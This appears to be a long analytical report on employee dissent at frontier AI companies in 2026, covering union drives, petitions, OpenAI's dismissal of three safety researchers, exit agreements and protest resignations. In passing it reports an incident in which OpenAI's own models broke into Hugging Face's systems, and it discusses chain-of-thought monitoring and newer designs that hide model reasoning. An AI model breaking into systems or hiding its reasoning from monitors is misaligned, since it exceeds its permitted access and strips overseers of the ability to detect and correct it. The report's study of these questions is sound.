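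Steinhorn's account relies on Liguori and two anonymous union supporters, who believe their position is strong. A recent vote elsewhere gives reason for caution. In November, UK staff at the video game company Rockstar rejected union recognition by 75.3% to 24.7%, on a turnout of 93.2% (Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026)). Rockstar is in a different industry and its dispute had different causes, but the vote shows that colleagues may not share union members' enthusiasm.

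The DeepMind organisers may gain votes from people who care more about their own jobs than about military work. Unite and CWU had earlier campaigned across Google's UK offices over layoffs, pay and disciplinary procedures (Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*). Google still had no recognised union in Britain in May 2026. In November it let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

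### Campaigns across companies

In February 2026, about 800 Google employees and 100 OpenAI employees signed a joint letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to allow unrestricted military use of its models. The Pentagon punished Anthropic anyway, and Google and OpenAI later signed deals that allowed all lawful uses. OpenAI tightened its terms after staff and users protested, but Google's contract appears weaker than OpenAI's. More Google employees signed the joint letter than had signed the one to Pichai by the time Google made its deal. The joint letter may have appealed to more people because it concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons rather than all classified work. Liguori believes DeepMind's staff broadly agree on those two issues.

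A much larger campaign began with the petition *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, the week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The petition warns that AI may soon automate much of AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support international work on technical and governance methods to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but does not ask the signatories' employers to stop anything.

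*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from that day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Anthropic's signatories would be about a tenth of the roughly 5,300 employees it had later in the year. Google's were about 0.1% of Alphabet's employees, but that figure understates support among Google's researchers because many of its employees don't work on AI.

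The signatories included senior executives such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the petition, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The commentator thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years, partly because so many people inside the companies were willing to sign.

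The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff started in September, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic over safety. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it on social media and encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". The group wants to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments, according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times. This could be more practical than another petition, because companies have already agreed to these commitments. There is no public case yet of the coalition getting a company to keep a commitment.

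### Whether researchers changed company policy

The OpenAI employees who say they softened the company's resistance to regulation can cite its support for two state bills. According to Curi, OpenAI had by October backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. An OpenAI investor said that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

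OpenAI instead points to what it has seen in its own technology, while people close to the companies point to safety incidents and political backlash. If some regulation was inevitable, a company could gain more by shaping the rules than by fighting them.

The dates fit both accounts, because the summer's incidents made researchers more outspoken and lawmakers more determined at the same time. OpenAI's late support for the California bill may mean that management gave in to its staff, or that the company expected the bill to pass and wanted some credit. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know what OpenAI's leaders planned before the researchers complained, or how a company with equally bad incidents but quieter staff behaved.

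Greg Brockman's cancelled $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group is better evidence of staff influence, because researchers had openly criticised that group. But the group may also have become a political liability, and a donation is much easier to cancel than a product.

The executives' calls for a slowdown are harder to attribute to staff, since some executives had said similar things before the petition. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause dangerous AI work. Altman and Hassabis had called for an international watchdog to vet advanced models (Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Signing *Pacing the Frontier* was therefore easy for an executive, especially since it was addressed to the government. The day after its publication, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI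 development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The events of September provide stronger evidence. After Coxon resigned, employees at several companies urged their top executives to pause development. The same week, Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Staff pressure probably affected when Altman and Amodei spoke and how strongly. But the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed people well before that week, and Coxon cited such incidents as a reason for leaving.

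Incidents and staff pressure overlap as explanations. Executives learn what an incident means partly from the researchers who investigate it, and researchers are more persuasive when they can point to something that has already gone wrong. Staff may have turned general alarm into specific demands.

Agreement on the need for a slowdown did not settle whether to continue developing the most advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and they worried about Chinese competitors and that agreeing to slow down together might break antitrust law. In November, more than two dozen people told Axios that researchers and executives remained divided over the question, Mint reported.

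Together with Google's military contracts, these cases suggest that staff have the most influence when executives can agree without giving up much. OpenAI could back a state bill, and Brockman could keep his $25 million, without losing a customer. Google would have lost a contract and risked retaliation from the Pentagon. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on few cases. Maven is a partial exception, since Google gave up more business than the original contract was worth.

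### The complaint from Washington

Some people in Washington blame staff dissent for the AI companies' inconsistency on regulation. Curi also reported that researchers had complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, and that any future government agreement might have to satisfy a company's top scientists as well as its executives.

The complaint has some merit. A legislator who negotiates with a company's lobbyist for three months needs to know whether the company will keep its position. But some of the critics may just dislike the companies' new positions, and a White House official praised OpenAI as a partner. Companies also have good reason to change their position on audits after their own models break into another company's systems. A reversal is harder to excuse when it follows from objections that researchers would have raised months earlier if asked.

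A company can avoid some of these reversals by consulting its researchers before its lobbyists take a position. If a state senator introduces an auditing bill, for example, the policy team could circulate a two-page draft of the company's position and collect objections for two weeks. The lobbyists could then tell the senator which points are settled and which the company might reconsider after its next round of safety tests.

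## Dismissing staff who have raised concerns

A frontier AI company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. But staff who raise safety concerns often know the most sensitive secrets, and some talk to outside evaluators as part of their job. When the company dismisses one of them for mishandling information, colleagues have to guess whether it was enforcing a rule or punishing someone for speaking up. If they suspect punishment, they may keep their concerns to themselves.

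A company can also dismiss someone both for breaking a rule and for raising a concern, so proof that they broke the rule doesn't settle why the company dismissed them. Suppose the researcher who found that the border agency's model invents names also emails forty test results to an outside laboratory without permission, which breaks the company's confidentiality rules. If the company dismisses the researcher but only warned a salesperson who emailed out a similar file last year, the complaint about invented names may have made the difference.

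OpenAI came under this suspicion in October 2026, after it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang.

### The researchers and the leak inquiry

Balesni and Korbak had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

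All three had publicly voiced alarm. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI had therefore tolerated at least some open criticism from its staff.

The researchers were especially worried about losing a way to monitor AI models. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and staff can read it to catch a model planning something harmful. Newer designs could let models do more of this reasoning without writing it down. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says that Balesni and colleagues drafted a proposal in August for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.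 He said OpenAI also authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with its inquiry, so Korbak was also in touch with him, on OpenAI's internal Slack and the encrypted messaging app Signal.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. It had some reason to fear losing secrets, because that autumn the authorities arrested a man for allegedly bugging its meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Security investigators questioned several employees and asked Balesni, Korbak and Wang to unlock their personal phones.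 Some of the chats with Greenblatt were set to delete themselves. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in separate meetings, all held at 2 p.m.

### What each side says

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He added in the same post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring.

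Balesni was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI thought he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

Wang said the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked it to remove that access nearly a year earlier. She said that in September she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which suggests that OpenAI objected to how Wang used it. The mail system's logs would probably show whether she opened one message or many.

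On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies. They wrote that they had served the company's mission, kept to "the working norms of the time" and coordinated their outside contacts with directors and top executives (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from what he shared, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three asked OpenAI to bring in outside safety auditors as it had promised, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and support open discussion with outside researchers. They also asked for clear rules about working with outsiders, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

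OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement, reproduced in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They added that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In an internal memo, OpenAI said it "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. This agreement is not evidence of why the three were fired, and thezvi pointed out that OpenAI would have expressed it whether or not it was sincere.

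| Disputed point | The researchers | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did they break the rules? | They followed the working norms of the time | They broke clear policies more than once |
| Did they mishandle secrets? | They never shared confidential information outside the company | Yes, and not only in their work with evaluators |
| Was it wrong to use Signal? | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice | Signal was not approved, but this was not the sole reason |
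| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They raised safety concerns or worked with outsiders | An investigation found a significant breach of trust |

Both sides accept that Korbak and Balesni had permission for at least some contact with outside evaluators, that some messages went through Signal, and that monitoring models' reasoning is important. The public does not know what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, who received it, or who gave The Information its story. The three and Greenblatt all deny giving The Information the story, and OpenAI's statement did not accuse any of them of doing so.

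The deleted messages cannot settle the matter, because they could have contained a leak or nothing of interest. A company can reasonably object when staff delete their exchanges with someone it suspects, but its objection is much stronger if it had already told them to keep such messages.

### Whether colleagues became afraid to speak

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a stake in the dispute, though frightened colleagues might confide in him. thezvi noticed that current OpenAI employees had not commented on the dismissals. They may have been afraid, but they may also have been following legal advice or waiting to learn the facts.

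OpenAI could measure the effect by comparing the number of safety concerns it received before and after October, or by asking staff in an anonymous survey whether they would still raise one. It does not publish how many concerns it receives, so outsiders can't check.

Some staff will probably be less willing to raise concerns even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. They know that two colleagues who worked with METR no longer have jobs, but they cannot see the evidence. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan found that people hold back mainly when they feel unsafe, so an assurance that OpenAI welcomes debate will not help much if staff don't know which conversation led to Korbak losing his job.

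Politicians reacted before much was known. On 1 October, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). Four weeks later, 20 House Democrats, including Casar, wrote to Altman. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November.

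Their letter calls the researchers "apparent whistleblowers" dismissed for sharing information with an outside group. The researchers say they shared nothing confidential, so the label fits their warnings inside the company better than their contact with Greenblatt.

The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so models could ship on time. The report is not about retaliation, but it describes the kind of warning OpenAI would miss if such employees kept quiet.

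### What happened to the work with outside evaluators

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but that did not happen. Later in October OpenAI disclosed a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers had assessed its safety systems, although METR said the company had redacted some of the findings. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

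The agreements give the evaluators much less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack. METR's first assessment covers a single training run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and may explain the limits of its work publicly. But according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

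This is still a large increase from the summer. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face investigators had six days on site. The account is critical, and the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

The dismissals probably did not cause the limits. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, evaluators were already negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. During the Hugging Face inquiry, Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, had also wanted to keep METR away from OpenAI's intellectual property. The leak inquiry may have made an already cautious company more cautious.

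Under the most important new rule for staff, OpenAI approves a list of employees whom Apollo can interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This partly answers the letter's request for clear rules, since employees on the list know they are allowed to talk. It does little for an employee who is not on the list and fears retaliation, because OpenAI would find out about the conversation before it began. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

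In its October agreement with METR, Anthropic instead told staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Employees could still misjudge whether something belongs in a forbidden category, but they don't have to ask permission for every conversation.

### Two earlier cases

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He says he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's secrets were poorly protected from Chinese espionage, and that HR had officially warned him for sharing it with the board. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* relays his account that interviewers later asked about his views on safety and his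 team's loyalty to the company. OpenAI said that year that his concerns had not led to his dismissal.

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI accused him specifically of sharing a brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He considers the document harmless. Because he knew the accusation, he could dispute it, and others could ask whether the document contained any secrets. If his claim about the HR warning is accurate, it is more troubling than the dispute over the leak, because a board cannot oversee security when staff get into trouble for telling it about weaknesses.

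Google and Timnit Gebru disagree about whether she was dismissed. Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team and had co-written a paper about the risks of large language models. In late 2020, managers asked her to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. She set conditions and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. Google treated this as a resignation and ended her employment immediately. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also describes it as a firing.

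Google said the paper ignored relevant research and that the authors had not allowed enough time for internal review. At least one of Gebru's colleagues replied that Google had checked his own papers for sensitive material, but never for how well they covered other research. If that was the usual practice, Google held her to a stricter standard than her colleagues, which would support her account.

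### Telling enforcement from retaliation

Outsiders can seldom establish why an executive dismissed someone, but they can examine how the company carried out the dismissal. Five practices make it easier to recognise a dismissal as rule enforcement, and few of them appear in the public record of OpenAI's 2026 case.

A company should have written a rule before the conduct it punishes under that rule. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers appeal to working norms and asked for clearer rules. Korbak's defence would be weak if a policy from July told staff to use only approved channels with evaluators, but fairly good if OpenAI merely had no policy that approved Signal. The company could publish the relevant clause and its date without revealing anything about the three. Even a clear rule would not settle every case, since the law protects some disclosures that a company forbids.

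A dismissed employee should receive written reasons that name the act, the date and the rule. All three employees in the 2026 case say they received no written explanation of what they had mishandled, and OpenAI's statement did not address this. At least by the employees' own accounts, OpenAI did worse on this than it had in Aschenbrenner's case. It was also more specific about Ryan Beiermeister, the executive who opposed adult mode. OpenAI said publicly that it had dismissed her for sex discrimination, which she denies.

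Colleagues who did the same thing should get the same penalty whether or not they have raised concerns. OpenAI's investigators questioned employees besides the three, and if, say, ten of those others had used disappearing messages and kept their jobs, the suspicion of retaliation would grow considerably. It would shrink if similar conduct had previously led OpenAI to dismiss people who had raised no safety concerns.

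The investigator should not report to anyone the employee has criticised. OpenAI used its global security investigations team, so Korbak and Balesni's own managers do not appear to have run the inquiry. But the team was internal, and the public doesn't know who made the final decision. The two researchers had been arguing with the company over model designs and METR's access, so an inquiry by a law firm hired by outside directors would have been more convincing.

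An employee should also be able to appeal to somewho took no part in the decision. OpenAI's reporting policy has no appeal process, as the AI Whistleblower Initiative noted. The three researchers wrote to the board and its safety committee after their dismissal, but the public reply came from research leaders. OpenAI could have put them on paid leave, removed their access to its systems, and let a director hear them before making the dismissals final. This would have protected its secrets about as well as immediate dismissal did.

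Failing these tests does not show that OpenAI retaliated, because a company can handle a justified dismissal badly. Balesni later wrote that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep" (The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). Still, OpenAI has given its remaining staff very little information that could help them rule out retaliation.

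### Why a company says so little

OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private and that a public exchange would not resolve anything. Companies also have other reasons to say little about a dismissal. Describing a leaked secret may spread it further, witnesses may have spoken in confidence, and a former employee could sue for defamation. OpenAI's lawyers have had another reason to be careful about what the company says since 16 November, when California sued it over the Hugging Face attack, which two of the dismissed researchers had investigated, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

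These are good reasons not to publish the file, but weaker ones for not telling the three employees in writing what OpenAI says they did. Privacy rules protect the employees, and Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them with its specific concerns. The company's lawyers may have feared that such a letter would end up in court, but a company confident in its evidence has less reason to fear that.

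An independent reviewer could let the company avoid choosing between saying nothing and publishing everything. In the border-agency case, the reviewer would read the whole file and, with the researcher's consent, tell staff that the rule against sending out test results dated from March, that the evidence showed a breach, and that the company had dismissed two salespeople last year for the same thing. If the salespeople had received only warnings, the reviewer would have to say that too.

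## Resigning in protest, and what former staff may say

Employees who lose an argument inside a frontier AI company can resign and tell the public why. Unlike an internal objection, a public resignation shows outsiders that someone who knew the company well thought the problem was serious enough to give up a job over it.

A resignation in protest is weak evidence on its own. If 50 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees had quit in protest in autumn 2026, 99% would have stayed, and outsiders could not have told whether those who stayed disagreed with the 50 or agreed but needed the salary. People who leave may be more worried than their colleagues, or they may be richer or have better job offers. Their confidentiality agreements also usually still apply after they leave, so they can publish their conclusions but not the documents behind them.

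The silence of former staff is even harder to interpret when a contract forbids them to criticise the company. Many people who left OpenAI before May 2024 had signed such a contract.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. It barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which could be worth millions of dollars. Piper later published documents showing that OpenAI had given at least two people only seven days to sign. The company could also exclude former employees from the share sales that would let them turn their equity into cash.

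Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had left in April without signing the exit agreement. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth, so his refusal to sign was much stronger evidence of sincerity than an ordinary resignation.

Altman replied on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the term and was embarrassed by it. Piper then found his signature on 2023 company documents that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. The signature made his explanation harder to accept, though it doesn't prove he knew, since chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely.

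Within a week of the first article, OpenAI removed the non-disparagement term from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the term, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Kokotajlo kept his equity. OpenAI may never have carried out its threat, but it could still have silenced people, and nobody can count the criticisms they would otherwise have made.

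### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. The signatories made four requests of frontier AI companies, which the companies have met to very different degrees.

| Request | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
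| Don't forbid criticism about risks, or threaten people's vested pay over it | OpenAI and Anthropic have largely agreed. In October 2026, Google researchers protested against what they considered a lifetime gag |
| Let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI and Anthropic accept anonymous reports, but mostly through company officials. Neither has set up a channel that reaches all three |
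| Support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets | Staff at both companies criticise them in public. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers made the limits less clear |
| Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | No frontier AI company appears to have promised this |

In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that his company, too, had included non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. Anthropic wrote a similar commitment into its Responsible Scaling Policy that October.

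The companies' strongest objection is to the fourth request. An employee would have to judge alone that every other route had failed, and a mistake could reveal a dangerous technique to rivals or criminals. But the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. A company that wants to keep its secrets therefore has good reason to meet the second request properly, for instance by letting staff take confidential evidence to an outside body it has approved in advance.

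### Complaints about process and direction

A complaint can be about process, meaning how a company tests its models, funds its safety work or makes decisions, or about direction, meaning what it is building and how fast. A company can often fix a bad process without changing its plans, but someone who objects to its direction wants the plans to change. Kalinowski's objection to OpenAI's rushed Pentagon agreement was largely about process, while Hitzig's objection to advertising was mostly about direction.

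Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, the same week that Piper published her first article. He wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for some time. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

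The complaint about computing power was easy to check. In 2023, OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but Fortune reported that the team never received it. OpenAI could have published how much the team did receive. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning, so he evidently objected to how OpenAI was developing frontier AI rather than to developing it at all.

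Mrinank Sharma's complaint was much harder to act on because he gave no example of a decision in which the company had failed to follow its values. Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reported that he also suggested it was hard to make sure the company's values guided its actions. Anthropic does not appear to have answered that point publicly.

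David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with major launches, had left the company by early October. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that OpenAI was sprinting from launch to launch without enough care. He blamed a culture that begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He wanted AI companies to draw more on safety expertise from other fields and to wait for new science before creating much more capable systems.

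OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators, monitoring its models more closely, and pausing training or withholding models when necessary. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few days earlier, which supports the last claim. But the reply, as Mint reported it, did not address Robinson's point about other fields. OpenAI could have named any aviation or nuclear safety specialists it employs, or said it planned to hire some.

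### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). MPR News reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026).

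His complaint was almost entirely about where AI companies were heading, as he worried that pressure to race would force them to cut corners. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals (The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). He also rejects the label "whistleblower", because he said publicly what researchers already discuss privately and gave away no company secrets (Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*).

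Axios reported that Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity to leave. He had been there for four months and left two months before his shares would have started to vest. He still holds equity in OpenAI, and when a Stanford professor asked him in November why he hadn't given it up, he called it "blood money" but said he liked money (NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*). That answer may have weakened his moral authority somewhat. But the slowdown he is asking for could lower the value of his OpenAI shares, which is a reason to think he means it.

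Some AI enthusiasts see the resignation as part of a coordinated campaign for regulation that would favour the largest companies. Coxon says he made the decision to leave on his own, then asked friends and people in the AI safety community for advice. Some of them quickly promoted his posts, and some of their organisations have funders connected to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. This helps explain why so many people read the posts, but it has no bearing on whether he was right.

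Anthropic replied two days later through a spokesperson, who told CBS News that the company had always been open about AI's risks and built models with some of the industry's strongest safeguards (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*), two claims Coxon had not disputed.

Amodei engaged with the argument more directly, telling CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*. He also said that Coxon had been criticising the industry's pace and not Anthropic, which is only partly accurate. Coxon did blame the race, and Amodei recalled him describing Anthropic as the most responsible company in it, but Coxon had also written that Anthropic was not acting responsibly.

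### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Several of Coxon's former colleagues publicly supported him and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, estimated the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown (The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*).

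These posts made Coxon's resignation much stronger evidence than it would have been alone, because the people who wrote them had no departure to justify and still had to face their managers. There is no public sign that Anthropic penalised Hubinger or Marks. In a staff group chat quoted by The Irish Times, one Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying".

But the colleagues agreed only that AI could kill everyone and that researchers don't know how to prevent it. Hubinger did not agree that Anthropic was irresponsible. He said it was "trying its best" and clarified that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about future systems that improve themselves (Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026)).

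The resignation also prompted others to speak. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join the evaluator METR and had meant to explain his reasons later. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

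Staff at several companies then pressed their executives for a pause. In his 12 September essay on slowing down, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to improve alignment (PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026)). His plan called for placing outside evaluators in the companies, shared limits among companies in democracies, and eventually agreements with authoritarian governments.

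### Whether to leave or stay

Exactly a month after Coxon's resignation, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, published an open letter in Transformer asking researchers who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies. Bengio argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also warned researchers about motivated reasoning, having played down the dangers of his own research for years because he loved doing it.

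Bengio rejects the argument that a responsible company has to reach self-improving AI before China or a careless rival does. He points out that each American company believes only it would use the technology morally. At most one of them can be right, so most people who stay for this reason must be mistaken. Bengio thinks they are all mistaken, because no company or country is ready to build such a system safely.

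Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, including access to far more information and resources than outsiders have. He also has an interest in the outcome, since he is recruiting for his nonprofit LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, so he can offer at least some of the people he is addressing another job.

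Amodei replies to such arguments that if Anthropic goes too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology". That is mainly a reason for the company to keep going. An individual researcher has to ask what would happen to their work if they left. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would still train models and need someone to align them, and the replacement might be less experienced or less worried. A pretraining researcher has less reason to stay, because a gap in that team slows the development of more capable models. Bengio's call therefore seems most persuasive for people who make models more powerful, though many who put safety first do other work.

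Influence over colleagues and executives is another reason to stay. Pamela Mishkin stressed it when she announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned, and Hirschman's example of the railway that lost its loudest critics supports her point. But staff who stay must use that influence for it to matter. Coxon told TIME that many colleagues had accepted the race and just tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Someone who stays to change the company should be able to name a decision they have affected, or an event that would make them leave.

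Coxon is no longer sure that he chose correctly. In November he said that he might have had more impact "by staying and doing safety research", and that he might go back. People who resign in future probably can't count on the audience he had. Robinson began his own essay by admitting that such resignations had become a cliché.

Some people can leave and still keep some access to the companies. Benton's new employer, METR, has agreements to examine both OpenAI and Anthropic. He wants companies to disclose progress towards self-improving AI, report accidents and near misses, and let independent assessors check whether they meet minimum safety standards (Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*). An evaluator can press for these changes, but sees only what its agreement with the company allows.

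### What a company can learn from a departure

People who are leaving can be more candid than their colleagues because their manager no longer decides their pay, but they may still want a reference or worry about their equity. The company should therefore settle the financial terms of their departure before the exit interview and have someone outside the team conduct it.

Suppose the engineer who objected to the border contract resigns on 2 July, two days after the chief executive signed it. The interviewer could ask which decision led to the resignation, whom the engineer told, how they replied, and what would have made the engineer stay. If the chief executive never sent the written answer due on 26 June, the company has found a fault it can fix. If the engineer read the answer and still thinks nobody should work for border agencies, a better process would probably not have prevented the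 resignation.

A single interview can mislead, so the company should ask everyone who leaves the same questions, including those who go quietly to a rival. It could also ask current staff, in an anonymous survey, whether they share the most common complaints. Coxon had moved from pretraining to safety research only a week before he resigned. An interviewer could have asked whether he would have stayed if he had moved earlier, or would have left Anthropic whatever his job there.

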